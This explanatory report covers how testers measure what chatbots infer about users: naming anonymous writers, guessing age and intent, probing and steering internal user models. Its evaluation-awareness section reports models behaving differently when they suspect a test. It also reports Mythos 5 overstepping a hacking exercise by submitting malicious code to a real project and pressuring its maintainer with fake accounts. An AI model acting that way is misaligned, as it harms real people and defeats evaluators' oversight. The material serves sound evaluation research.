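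This method can return no match, so Lermen and colleagues report both recall and precision. Recall here is the share of people with a match in the pool who are matched correctly, and precision is the share of proposed matches that are correct. If 1,000 people have a match and the method proposes 700 matches, 630 of them correct, its recall is 63% and its precision is 90%. Requiring more confidence before proposing a match usually raises precision and lowers recall.

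Lermen and colleagues report up to 68% recall at 90% precision, while the best method without language models stayed near zero. When they matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, recall fell from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000. Recall also rose with the amount people revealed. In a harder test that used only opinions about films, it was 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

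The people in the Hacker News test had put a link to their LinkedIn page in their own profile. Lermen and colleagues removed the link and other direct identifiers, but they acknowledge that people who do this probably cared less about anonymity and may be easier to find. Most of their tests also assumed that everyone had a match somewhere in the pool. Precision falls when that isn't so:

precision = p × R / (p × R + p × W + (1 − p) × F)

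Here p is the share of people who have a match, R is recall, W is the share of people with a match whom the method matches wrongly, and F is the share of people without a match for whom it proposes one. Suppose R is 50%, and W and F are both 5%. If everyone has a match, precision is 91%. If only one person in ten does, the same method's precision is 50%. The method can offset this drop by proposing matches only when its confidence is very high. Lermen and colleagues estimate that it could keep 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, while still finding about 9% of the people who have one.

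The same arithmetic applies to naming a writer from one text. A test that uses only well-known authors doesn't measure how many wrong names a model would produce for texts by ordinary people.

### Kelsey Piper's 125 words

Most of the public discussion began in April 2026 with the journalist Kelsey Piper. She privately tested new models by pasting in about 1,000 words of her unpublished writing and asking who wrote it. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), earlier models generally gave flattering wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a draft column about a Ukrainian television comedy. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

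Piper (2026), in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, describes the checks she made. She had memory off and used the chatbot's incognito mode. A friend got the same answer on his own computer, and so did she through the API. Opus 4.7 also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. (The essay is about competitive debating, which she had written about elsewhere, so the subject may have helped.)

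The model failed to identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it named two other members, including Piper. She thinks that people in a subculture pick up each other's habits of style. One of her readers suggested that the model might favour her name because she was known for playing this guessing game, and another user reported that Opus 4.7 had attributed his blog post to her. Her test can't rule out such a bias, since a model that named Piper for anything resembling her work would pass it. Counting how often the model names her when given text by similar writers would settle the question.

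The model's explanations were often nonsense. Claude justified one guess by claiming that effective altruists famously love the 1942 film *To Be or Not to Be*, which Piper doubts. She concludes that the models pick up on tics in the prose and make up a reason afterwards. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon check 5,414 factual claims from four models' explanations against web searches, and it marked 96% as supported. Piper could still be right, because a true statement about an author may have played no part in the guess.

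Other writers soon repeated the test. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Opus 4.7 identified from 1,441 and 1,132 words of unpublished fiction and from 124 words of a eulogy for her mother. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026), jefftk recalls writing custom code in 2023 to identify people on a single forum, a task that now takes a one-line prompt. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the journalist Tom Chivers also got a correct answer, but he used part of his 2019 book, which may have been in the model's training data.

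Stevens (2026), who calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet, reports the most surprising success in *Claude knows who you are*. He gave Opus 4.7 a new description of a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had hardly ever mentioned online, and says the model reliably named him. He also told the model that another Claude had already identified him from the same conversation, which suggests a writer who has a public body of work and likes testing chatbots. When he tried this framing without the jiu-jitsu text, the model didn't name him, so the framing wasn't enough alone, though it may have narrowed the candidates.

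Account settings can also skew the test. One of Piper's readers couldn't reproduce her result at first, because the model kept naming writers listed in his saved preferences. When he deleted the list, it named Piper every time.

### Lost ability or reluctance?

After Anthropic released the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, several users reported that it refused to name the writer much more often, and gave wrong names when it did guess. One person whom Opus 4.7 had often identified got no correct answers from Opus 4.8. Another needed four rounds of persuasion before it would guess, and his name wasn't among its first twenty guesses, although it had earlier recognised him from 500 words of a different draft.

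Some users suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to decline, or even to pretend not to know. Others thought it had lost the ability, perhaps as a side effect of a change in training data, or that Opus 4.8 was weaker in general. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* presents it as better than its predecessor across benchmarks, which is some evidence against a general decline. But those benchmarks cover skills like coding and practical office work, so they wouldn't detect a loss this narrow.

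The refusals are better explained by reluctance to name the writer, and the wrong guesses by a lost ability to do so, but neither is conclusive. A model trained to be cautious about naming people might refuse more often when it is unsure, and a long attempt to persuade it can push its guess towards the wrong person. Results from a handful of users, each trying different prompts, are not enough to tell whether the model is unwilling or unable.

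Desai and colleagues' later work shows that reluctance alone can make a model look much worse at naming writers than it is. They gave Fable 5.2 the same 500 Reddit comments through the API and through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with its tools disabled and its usual instructions replaced. Asked simply which user wrote each comment, the model named the right one 157 times through the API and 22 times through Claude Code, where it declined 443 times. The reason it gave most often was the harm of naming the wrong person.

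The pattern of refusals can help show whether a model is unable to name the writer or is declining to. Through the API, most of the replies that named nobody said the model couldn't tell, and they were concentrated on authors it rated unfamiliar, as one would expect if it really didn't know. Through Claude Code, it also refused to name authors it knew well. *Truesight*, a proposed benchmark for this ability, recommends making the model choose from fixed options or, where the developer allows it, reading the probabilities it assigns to each, and so restricts its identification task to a list of candidates. If a model that refuses an open question still picks the right author from ten similar writers far more than 10% of the time, it has kept at least some of the ability. A score near 10% is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because a model that is avoiding the task could also choose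 badly.

### Controls for a test of naming

Most of these problems can be prevented with a few precautions:

- Turn off memory, saved preferences and web search, and keep the account holder's details out of the model's input. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Claude Code quote the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written.
- Use unpublished text, or text that appeared after the model's release. A stated training cutoff is less safe, since it may not cover the later stages of training.
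- Remove names and links. Report texts that cite the author's own work separately, and check how well the model does from the topic alone.
- Run the prompt without the text, to see whether the framing is enough to produce the name.
- Include obscure writers, and writers who resemble the well-known ones, to find out whether the model has favourite guesses.
- Repeat each attempt in a new chat and report how often the same name returns.
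- Count correct names, wrong names, refusals and "can't tell" separately. Wrong names matter most if anyone might act on the answer, because each one points at a person who didn't write the text.

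## Testing guesses about age, intent and whether the user is a tester

A user's age and intent should change a chatbot's answer. Its developer may want it to treat a child differently from an adult, and a burglar differently from a locksmith. A tester therefore has to check both whether the model guesses these traits correctly and how it acts on the guess. A model may also guess that the user is a tester, which can distort the results of every other test.

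### How ChatGPT and Claude pick out minors

ChatGPT's protections for minors depend on an age prediction for the whole account. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals that include the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. OpenAI also counts the user's stated age, but the prediction can override it.

OpenAI automatically moves accounts that seem to belong to minors into ChatGPT for Teens, which it announced in August (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). This version limits graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay and content that promotes extreme dieting. It also has no ads, reminds users to take breaks and steers homework requests towards a tutoring mode.

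If the system moves an adult by mistake, they get an email and can appeal through Persona, an outside verification company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images. It stops running age prediction on the account once the user has verified their age.

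Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude and makes new users affirm that they are adults. Its classifiers flag anyone who gives a younger age in conversation, and it disables the account if a review confirms this. When it described the system, Anthropic was still developing a classifier for subtler signs of youth. In some US states, Claude's mobile app also blocks people whom the phone's app store lists as minors, according to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. An adult blocked by mistake presumably has to get the store to correct its records.

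### Most of the people flagged may be adults

Even an accurate classifier will flag mostly adults as minors if few users are minors. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, 5% of them are minors, and the classifier correctly classifies 90% of each group.

| | Users | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 |
| Adults | 950,000 | 95,000 | 855,000 |

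Of the 140,000 people flagged, 95,000 (68%) are adults. If 10% of users were minors instead of 5%, adults would make up half of those flagged. If minors stayed at 5% and the classifier still caught 45,000 of them, it could flag only 5,000 adults for nine in ten flags to be correct. It would have to classify about 99.5% of all adults correctly.

OpenAI's help page says age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. In March 2026 The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18 at the time, so at that rate it would treat about 12 million of them as adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same figure but takes it from the same Journal report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

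The 12% error rate for minors is hard to judge without the error rate for adults, since a system that flagged everybody as a minor would miss none. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode, which shows that the error happens but not how often. Counting complaints or appeals would not show how the two rates compare, because an adult in teen mode gets a notice and has a reason to object, while a fourteen-year-old mistaken for an adult gets no notice and may not mind.

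### Thirteen in the chat, nineteen on the account

In *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested whether ChatGPT would detect minors using adult accounts. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT didn't move any of the accounts to the teen version, even when testers said outright that they were 13.

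In some replies, ChatGPT correctly gave the user's age as 13. So the language model had the age in its user model, but the teen protections depended on the account's age category, which did not change. A parent who saw replies written for a child could easily assume that the protections were on. A tester can avoid that mistake by checking the age category in ChatGPT's account settings.

The result doesn't provide an error rate. Seven days is a short time for a system that considers account age and usage patterns, and few 13-year-olds send 140 prompts a day. The result does suggest that stating an age in the chat isn't enough to change how a new account is classified, whereas Anthropic says the same statement triggers a review.

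Even a correct guess about age may not lead to an answer that suits the user's age. Common Sense Media ran identical mental health prompts on teen accounts before and after the August launch. The later replies were about half as long but harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade level to nearly a tenth-grade level. The testers found no difference in language, complexity or topic between replies to an account registered to a 13-year-old and replies to one registered to a 17-year-old. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings aren't necessarily what made the replies harder to read.

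### Guessing what a request is for

Intent is harder to test than age, because there is no document to check the guess against. Suppose three people ask the same question about how burglars get past a deadbolt. If one seems curious, perhaps because they are writing a crime novel, a general account will do. A locksmith may need technical detail. Someone who has just complained that an ex-partner changed the locks should probably get neither. The cues are in the conversation history and in what users say about themselves, and users can lie.

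*Who's Asking?* (2024), an early study by Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues, found that whether a safety-trained model gave a harmful answer depended on what sort of person it took the user to be. The model seemed to read dangerous requests more charitably from some kinds of user. The study also found that harmful content could remain in a model's internal representations even when its visible answer was safe. The models tested are now old and the rates probably don't apply to newer ones, but Holmov and colleagues more recently found, similarly, that changing the inferred intent changed whether a model refused.

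Developers' own tests often sort requests by how clear the intent is. Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm used single messages that were clearly concerning, benign or ambiguous. Its late-2025 models responded appropriately to 98.6% to 99.3% of the clearly concerning messages and refused fewer than 0.1% of the benign ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude gauges users' intent well, but a model hardly needs to infer anything about the user when the wording makes the risk obvious. The ambiguous messages test that inference better, and Anthropic gave no separate score for them. In longer conversations, where users reveal more as they go, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%.

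A tester also has to count errors in both directions, because a chatbot that sent everyone to a crisis hotline would get a perfect score on a test that counted only missed crises. Psychiatrists advising Common Sense Media judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in reply to 27. On prompts about depression that did call for one, the share of replies naming a crisis hotline fell from 63% before the teen launch to 3% after it.

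### Limiting the answer instead of judging the asker

In August 2025 OpenAI changed how it trained its models to handle risky requests. Until then it had mostly trained them to either help fully or refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed. That works badly for questions that both attackers and defenders ask, because the model must either trust users and give convincing liars full help, or refuse honest professionals as well.

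Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe the replacement in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Training penalises unsafe content, more heavily for more serious violations, and rewards safe answers for being helpful. A model can therefore explain how a type of attack works in general, leave out the steps needed to carry it out, and suggest something safer. OpenAI compared its older reasoning model o3 with GPT-5, which had the new training, and found GPT-5 more helpful and its remaining failures less severe. The two models differed in other ways too, but OpenAI also reports gains from controlled experiments that isolated the training method.

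This approach relies much less on guessing the user's intent, because the limit on dangerous detail is meant to apply whoever is asking. The guess still matters, since a novelist and a locksmith find different answers helpful.

The change also makes counting refusals a poor test, because a model might answer both the novelist and the angry ex-partner but give one of them far more usable detail. The tester has to compare the content of the answers.

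### Replacing the guess with a check

A limit that applies to everyone also restricts people with a good reason to need more. Someone defending a hospital's network may need the detail that the model withholds. One solution is to verify who the person is and relax the limits for them.

A company can check who its users are instead of relying on a model's guess. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking skills, only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5 lacks the safety classifiers that Anthropic builds into Fable 5, the version on general release. OpenAI checks users on a larger scale through age verification, and stops predicting the age of anyone who proves they are an adult.

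Verification has drawbacks. Some of the adults in TechRadar's article saw having to prove their age as an invasion of privacy. An invitation also establishes who an organisation is, but not what an individual employee wants from a particular request. A tester should therefore try the same requests from verified and unverified accounts, and check whether claiming to be a professional gets an unverified user any of the same help.

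### How well models recognise a test

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. An early sign came in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus remarked during a retrieval task that someone might have inserted an odd sentence to see whether it was paying attention. In many tests, a model that infers it is being tested is also inferring something about the user. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes how researchers have trained probes for evaluation awareness on pairs of prompts, one telling the model it is talking to a real user and the other telling it that it is talking to an AI evaluator.

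In the most direct test, as in the trait tests, researchers show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from an evaluation. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each of 12 models up to five questions about every transcript and scored the transcript by the share of answers that were "evaluation". They then calculated each model's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors.

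The method can mislead in two ways. A set of questions chosen for one model can underestimate another's AUROC by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose them separately for each model. The source of the "real" transcripts also matters. In a side experiment, all six models rated conversations with replies written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A tester who collects real conversations from one developer's chatbot and test conversations from another's may partly be measuring whether models can tell two writing styles apart.

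To measure how often models suspect a test without being asked, researchers search the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The rates vary widely. Anthropic found that voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, found that such awareness was extremely rare. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found it in 19% of hazardous episodes where the model responded once and 6% of those where it kept acting on feedback. Most of those cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

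These rates are lower bounds, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it. Probes in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separated test prompts from real ones in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. As with the trait probes, this result could partly reflect differences in the wording of the prompts.

### Suspicious models often behave better, but not always

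When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash voiced suspicion that it was being tested in the robot benchmark, it acted unsafely in 24% of episodes, compared with 39% when it didn't. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because a crudely dangerous scenario is more likely both to look like a test and to make a model refuse. One model in the benchmark reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but it decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured.

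Experiments that alter the model's reasoning provide stronger evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites 2025 work by Schoen and colleagues, who found that inserting or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often the model took covert actions.

If suspicion does cause better behaviour, its effect on an audit is easy to estimate:

measured unsafe rate = q × s + (1 − q) × n

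Here q is the share of test episodes in which the model suspects a test, s is its unsafe rate when it suspects one, and n is its unsafe rate when it doesn't. For DeepSeek, s is 24% and n is 39%. If it suspected a test in 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.89 would allow, its unsafe rate would be 27% in the audit and 36% in real use.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse if it concludes that its actions will have no consequences. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the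 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but he refused.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 correctly believed it was being tested, but it often wrongly concluded, using invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. This mistaken belief may not explain the attacks, and it looks at least partly like an excuse. Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) also found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate.

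Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, and they also said more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks could come from better training or from better recognition of tests. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The attack rates can't show which explanation is right, because they would fall in either case.

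### What an audit is worth when the model recognises it

If a model behaves well in a test that it recognises, it might not behave as well with ordinary users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Bad behaviour in a recognised test is easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence even when the model calls the situation a simulation in its reasoning. The July incident supports this advice, because the maintainer was real.

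Tests that compare how a model treats different users are probably easy for the model to recognise. A tidy message that gives the user's age, ethnicity and job and then asks a textbook question doesn't look much like ordinary chat. A model that took it for a fairness test might give every user the same careful answer. Finding no difference between groups would then be weak evidence about ordinary chats, where a user's traits come through in spelling and subject matter. If the answers did differ, the test's artificiality would be a less likely explanation, but the tester would still have to show that the trait caused the difference.

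The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic and then check whether models can still tell them from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. A tester comparing how a model treats different users can run the same check by mixing the test conversations with real ones and asking the model, in a fresh chat, which are which. It also helps to report results separately for runs in which the model voiced suspicion. If the other runs give the same result, that is only mildly reassuring, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

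## Reading and changing the model's picture of the user from inside

Asking a model what it has inferred about its user is unreliable, because it may refuse to answer. A tester with access to the model's activations can look for the inference there, then change it and check whether the model's answers change too.

### How a linear probe works

A model's activations at one layer and token are a list of numbers, 5,120 of them in Llama-2-Chat-13B. Testers often use the list at the last token because the model predicts the next word from that position, so any information from earlier messages that affects the prediction must be there by the final layer.

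Call this list h. A linear probe for the trait "female" multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

P(female) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is the constant, or bias. The total before conversion, z, is the *logit*. A logit of 0 converts to a probability of 50%, 2 to 88%, and −2 to 12%.

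To find w and b, the tester runs the model on chats labeled with the user's trait and saves h for each one. A training program adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels. The tester then measures the probe's accuracy on chats left out of its training.

As a toy example, suppose h has only two numbers, 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −0.5. The weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, adding b gives a logit of 2, and the probe gives an 88% chance that the user is female.

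### Why steering tests cause

An accurate probe shows only a correlation. It may be detecting cues in the user's words, and the model may not use that information.

Steering tests whether the information matters. The tester replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction, often the probe's own weights, and α sets how far to push. The model then writes its answer from the altered activations. In the toy example, pushing by −1.6 along w changes h to −0.4 and −1.8. The logit becomes −2, and the chance of "female" falls to 12%.

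The arithmetic guarantees the new reading, so the evidence has to come from what the model writes. If the later layers don't use this direction, the answer stays the same. If the answer changes from a dress to a suit, something along the direction affects the model's answers. The user's message hasn't changed, so its wording can't explain the difference. The tester should also try a push of the same size in a random direction, in case any disturbance would have changed the answer.

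### Four traits in one model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, applied both methods to Llama-2-Chat-13B. They found no suitable collection of real chats with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate 13,900 chats with users of a specified age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. A typical prompt asked for a conversation with a male user and said the conversation must reflect his gender. When GPT-4 guessed the traits from the chats, it agreed with the labels 88% of the time on age, 93% on gender and 95% on socioeconomic status. It couldn't judge education unless the chat stated it.

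They trained two kinds of probe. For the *reading probes*, they added "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's last message, as the start of the chatbot's reply, and took the activations at the end of that phrase. For the *control probes*, they took the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the model answers. The added phrase works rather like a question, so a reading probe may detect a guess that the model would not otherwise have made.

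For the steering test, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions per trait whose answers might depend on that trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards contrasting groups such as adolescents and older adults. GPT-4 then had to match the answers to the groups. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Trait | Accuracy, reading probe | Accuracy, control probe | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
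|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The control probes were slightly less accurate than the reading probes but steered better on every trait, so the most accurate probe isn't necessarily the best one for changing behaviour. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steered better because they were trained on messages asking for many different things, while the reading probes were trained on one fixed sentence.

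The success rates show that these directions can change answers. But the researchers picked questions that were likely to be sensitive and compared contrasting groups, so the rates don't measure how often a user's traits change answers in ordinary chats.

Some of the changes were hard to defend. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its picture of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available. Recommending the cheaper connecting flights might have been helpful tailoring, but the chatbot gave false information instead.

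### A dashboard for the user model

Chen and colleagues then built TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel that shows the model's reading of all four traits, each with a percentage. Every trait starts as "unknown" and updates during the chat. Users can also correct a reading. If a user sets "male" to 100%, for example, the model gives a new answer steered in that direction.

Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the panel's readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. However, all 19 participants had degrees and 17 were under 35. Always answering "adult, college-educated, female" would have scored higher, at about 86%, assuming neither of the two older participants was over 64. So we can't infer much from the 78% about how well the probes work on real people.

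The panel was also less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%), averaged over all turns. One man saw it label him female while the chatbot recommended dresses. The label was wrong but matched the chatbot's behaviour, a pattern the researchers saw several times. Choi and colleagues later used PRISM to measure the same gap between the model's belief about a user and the truth.

Nearly half the participants got answers they considered biased when they changed the settings. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status. Three got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One woman said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her profile. Knowing which setting they had changed could have influenced what participants noticed, so their reports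 are better treated as leads to test than as measurements.

Most people liked having the panel. They rated their wish to see the user model at 6.1 out of 7 on average, though five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them and seven worried about privacy. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether those guesses were correct. That trust could be misplaced, since a chatbot that correctly guesses someone's age can still answer their question incorrectly.

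### When stereotypes outweigh what the user said

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* that a model asked to write a conversation reflecting a man's gender relies mostly on stereotypes. A probe trained on these invented chats therefore can't separate the trait from the stereotype.

They built 14,000 chats from templates instead. The simulated user opens with either a plain greeting or one that states a trait, such as "I am a 16-year-old". Six requests for advice follow, about food, drinks, hobbies or personality. These mention either neutral things, such as bread, or things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup or beer. They trained the probes only on the greetings, with "no information" as one of the possible labels, so if a probe's reading shifts after the user mentions miso soup, stereotypes in its training data can't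 be the reason.

Stereotypical content shifted the probes' readings when users had not stated their race. Gemma 2 9B's probe classified the user as Asian in 7.4% of neutral chats and 98.8% of chats with stereotypically Asian content. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Yet when the user asked directly about their own traits, no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. The stereotype was more visible in answers to indirect questions. After stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a story about the user visiting a festival from their own culture, with Korean street food and K-pop.

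In other chats, the stereotypes contradicted what the user had said. For users who said they were non-binary or white, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of chats and the stated group in 24% to 39%. Llama's probe matched stated traits more often, but still predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Six stereotyped requests in a row is a lot, so the rates in ordinary chats are probably lower.

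Gemma's answers changed less than its probe readings. In answers to indirect questions, mentions of the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points. A tester who reported only the probe results would overstate the change users see.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then steered each model back towards the trait the user had stated. They checked the effect by finding which group's name the model gave the highest probability as the next word after "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait. The stated group ranked first in more than 77% of chats, and for many groups it ranked first in all of them. The models' answers also mentioned the stated group more often. Very strong steering reduced the answer to only the group's name.

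Steering towards "no information" was much less successful. Answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. This may be because the probe learned to distinguish a plain greeting from one that states a trait, which may have little to do with undoing an inference from later messages. The method worked when the user had stated a trait that could be restored, but mostly failed when the user had stated none, as is usual in real chats.

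### What a single emoji does

Six stereotyped requests change a reading, but they don't show how much any one word contributes. *What gives you away*, a study posted in August 2026, measured this with 520 minimal pairs. It changed one feature at a time in 48 neutral messages on everyday subjects and recorded how far the probes' logits moved in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model.

A single emoji had the largest effect on the gender reading. It moved the logit by 0.62 on average, about 18 times as far as a random edit. It flipped the reading in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female.

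| Edit | Trait | Readings that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an emoji | Gender | 15% |
| Adding an emoji | Socioeconomic status | 25% |
| Adding an emoji | Mood | 50% |
| Adding a word like "cheapest" or "five-star" | Socioeconomic status | 27% |
| Writing in lowercase or dropping punctuation | Education | 7% |
| Adding typos | Education | 8% |

Luxury words flipped the socioeconomic reading in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget words did so in only 1 of 16. More complex grammar raised the education reading. Using British spelling or writing "I am" instead of "I'm" had almost no effect on the reading of any trait.

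An emoji at the end of a message sits close to the token the probe reads, which could have exaggerated the effect. An emoji in the middle still shifted the probe's reading 89% as much, so position explains little of the effect. The author also retrained the probes on three larger models, including the Gemma and Llama models that Neplenbroek and colleagues used. The overall pattern was very similar, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, but the emoji's standardised effect on gender was less than half as large in two of the three.

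The author used *activation patching* to find where in the network the information travels. This method copies activations from one message of a pair into the other, layer by layer, and measures how much of the difference remains. In early layers, the difference stayed near the edited word. It then spread to other positions and eventually reached the last token, where the probe could detect it.

In one demonstration, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, and the probe gave a 0.88 probability that the user was male. Adding an emoji changed this to a 0.90 probability of female, and the reply focused more on anxiety and reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the activations back towards male, that emphasis disappeared. This is evidence that the inferred gender affected the reply, but it is only one example, and an unusual one, because the emoji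 moved the probe's logit by about 4.2, nearly seven times the average.

### Is the male default in the model or the probe?

The same study found that almost everything read as male. A neutral message scored 0.94, which is a logit of 2.75. "As a dad of three" scored 0.996, a logit of 5.5, and "as a mum of three" scored 0.50, a logit of 0. Both phrases moved the logit by 2.75, in opposite directions, but the neutral message already read so strongly as male that "mum" only brought the score to even.

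The 15% flip rate also depends on this default, though the average shift of 0.62 does not. An average emoji takes a neutral message from 2.75 to 2.13, which still reads as male with probability 0.89. If neutral messages started at 0.3, the same emoji would flip the reading.

A reader of the study suggested that the default might come from the probe, whose constant b shifts every reading by the same amount. The author replied that the original probes were trained on equal numbers of men and women, so they shouldn't favor either. But all the training chats were supposed to reflect a gender, so the probe never learned where a message without gender cues should fall. It could separate the invented men from the invented women well and still classify neutral messages as male.

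Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes show how much a probe's training data matters. They classify a plain greeting as "no information" because their training data included plain greetings with that label.

Some evidence suggests that the model has a default too. When the author asked it whether the user was male or female after one neutral message, it answered male 78% of the time. Further tests of the probe gave 85%. But a forced choice can create its own default, and when Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 models for stories about the user, the models nearly always made the main character female. Both the model and the probe probably contribute, but these figures can't separate their effects.

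Differences between paired messages are therefore safer to interpret than absolute readings, but they can still mislead. The probe scored "I have a husband" as female, but it scored "My husband and I" as slightly more male than "My wife and I", apparently because it was responding more to the male word "husband" than to what the word implies about the speaker. The author doubts that this would happen in larger models.

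### Traits that travel together

An emoji changed the readings of gender, socioeconomic status and mood all at once. Steering can have the same kind of side effect. If a tester adds αv to change the gender reading, the logit of the socioeconomic probe changes by

α(w_status · v)

where w_status is that probe's list of weights. This is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. Otherwise, a push meant to change the user's gender also changes their apparent wealth, and either could be the reason for a different answer. Chen and colleagues list the assumption that traits are independent among their limitations. A tester can check for the problem by recording every probe's reading after each push, though this catches only the traits that have probes.

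Race is particularly hard to isolate. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained race probes on three open-weight models and looked for neurons (single units inside a layer) that pointed in the same direction as the probes. They checked which words each neuron promoted. Some promoted the names of racial groups, but others promoted places, languages or surnames. One Llama neuron for "Black" promoted "Jamaica", "Caribbean" and "Jazz", and one for "Asian" promoted Chinese surnames.

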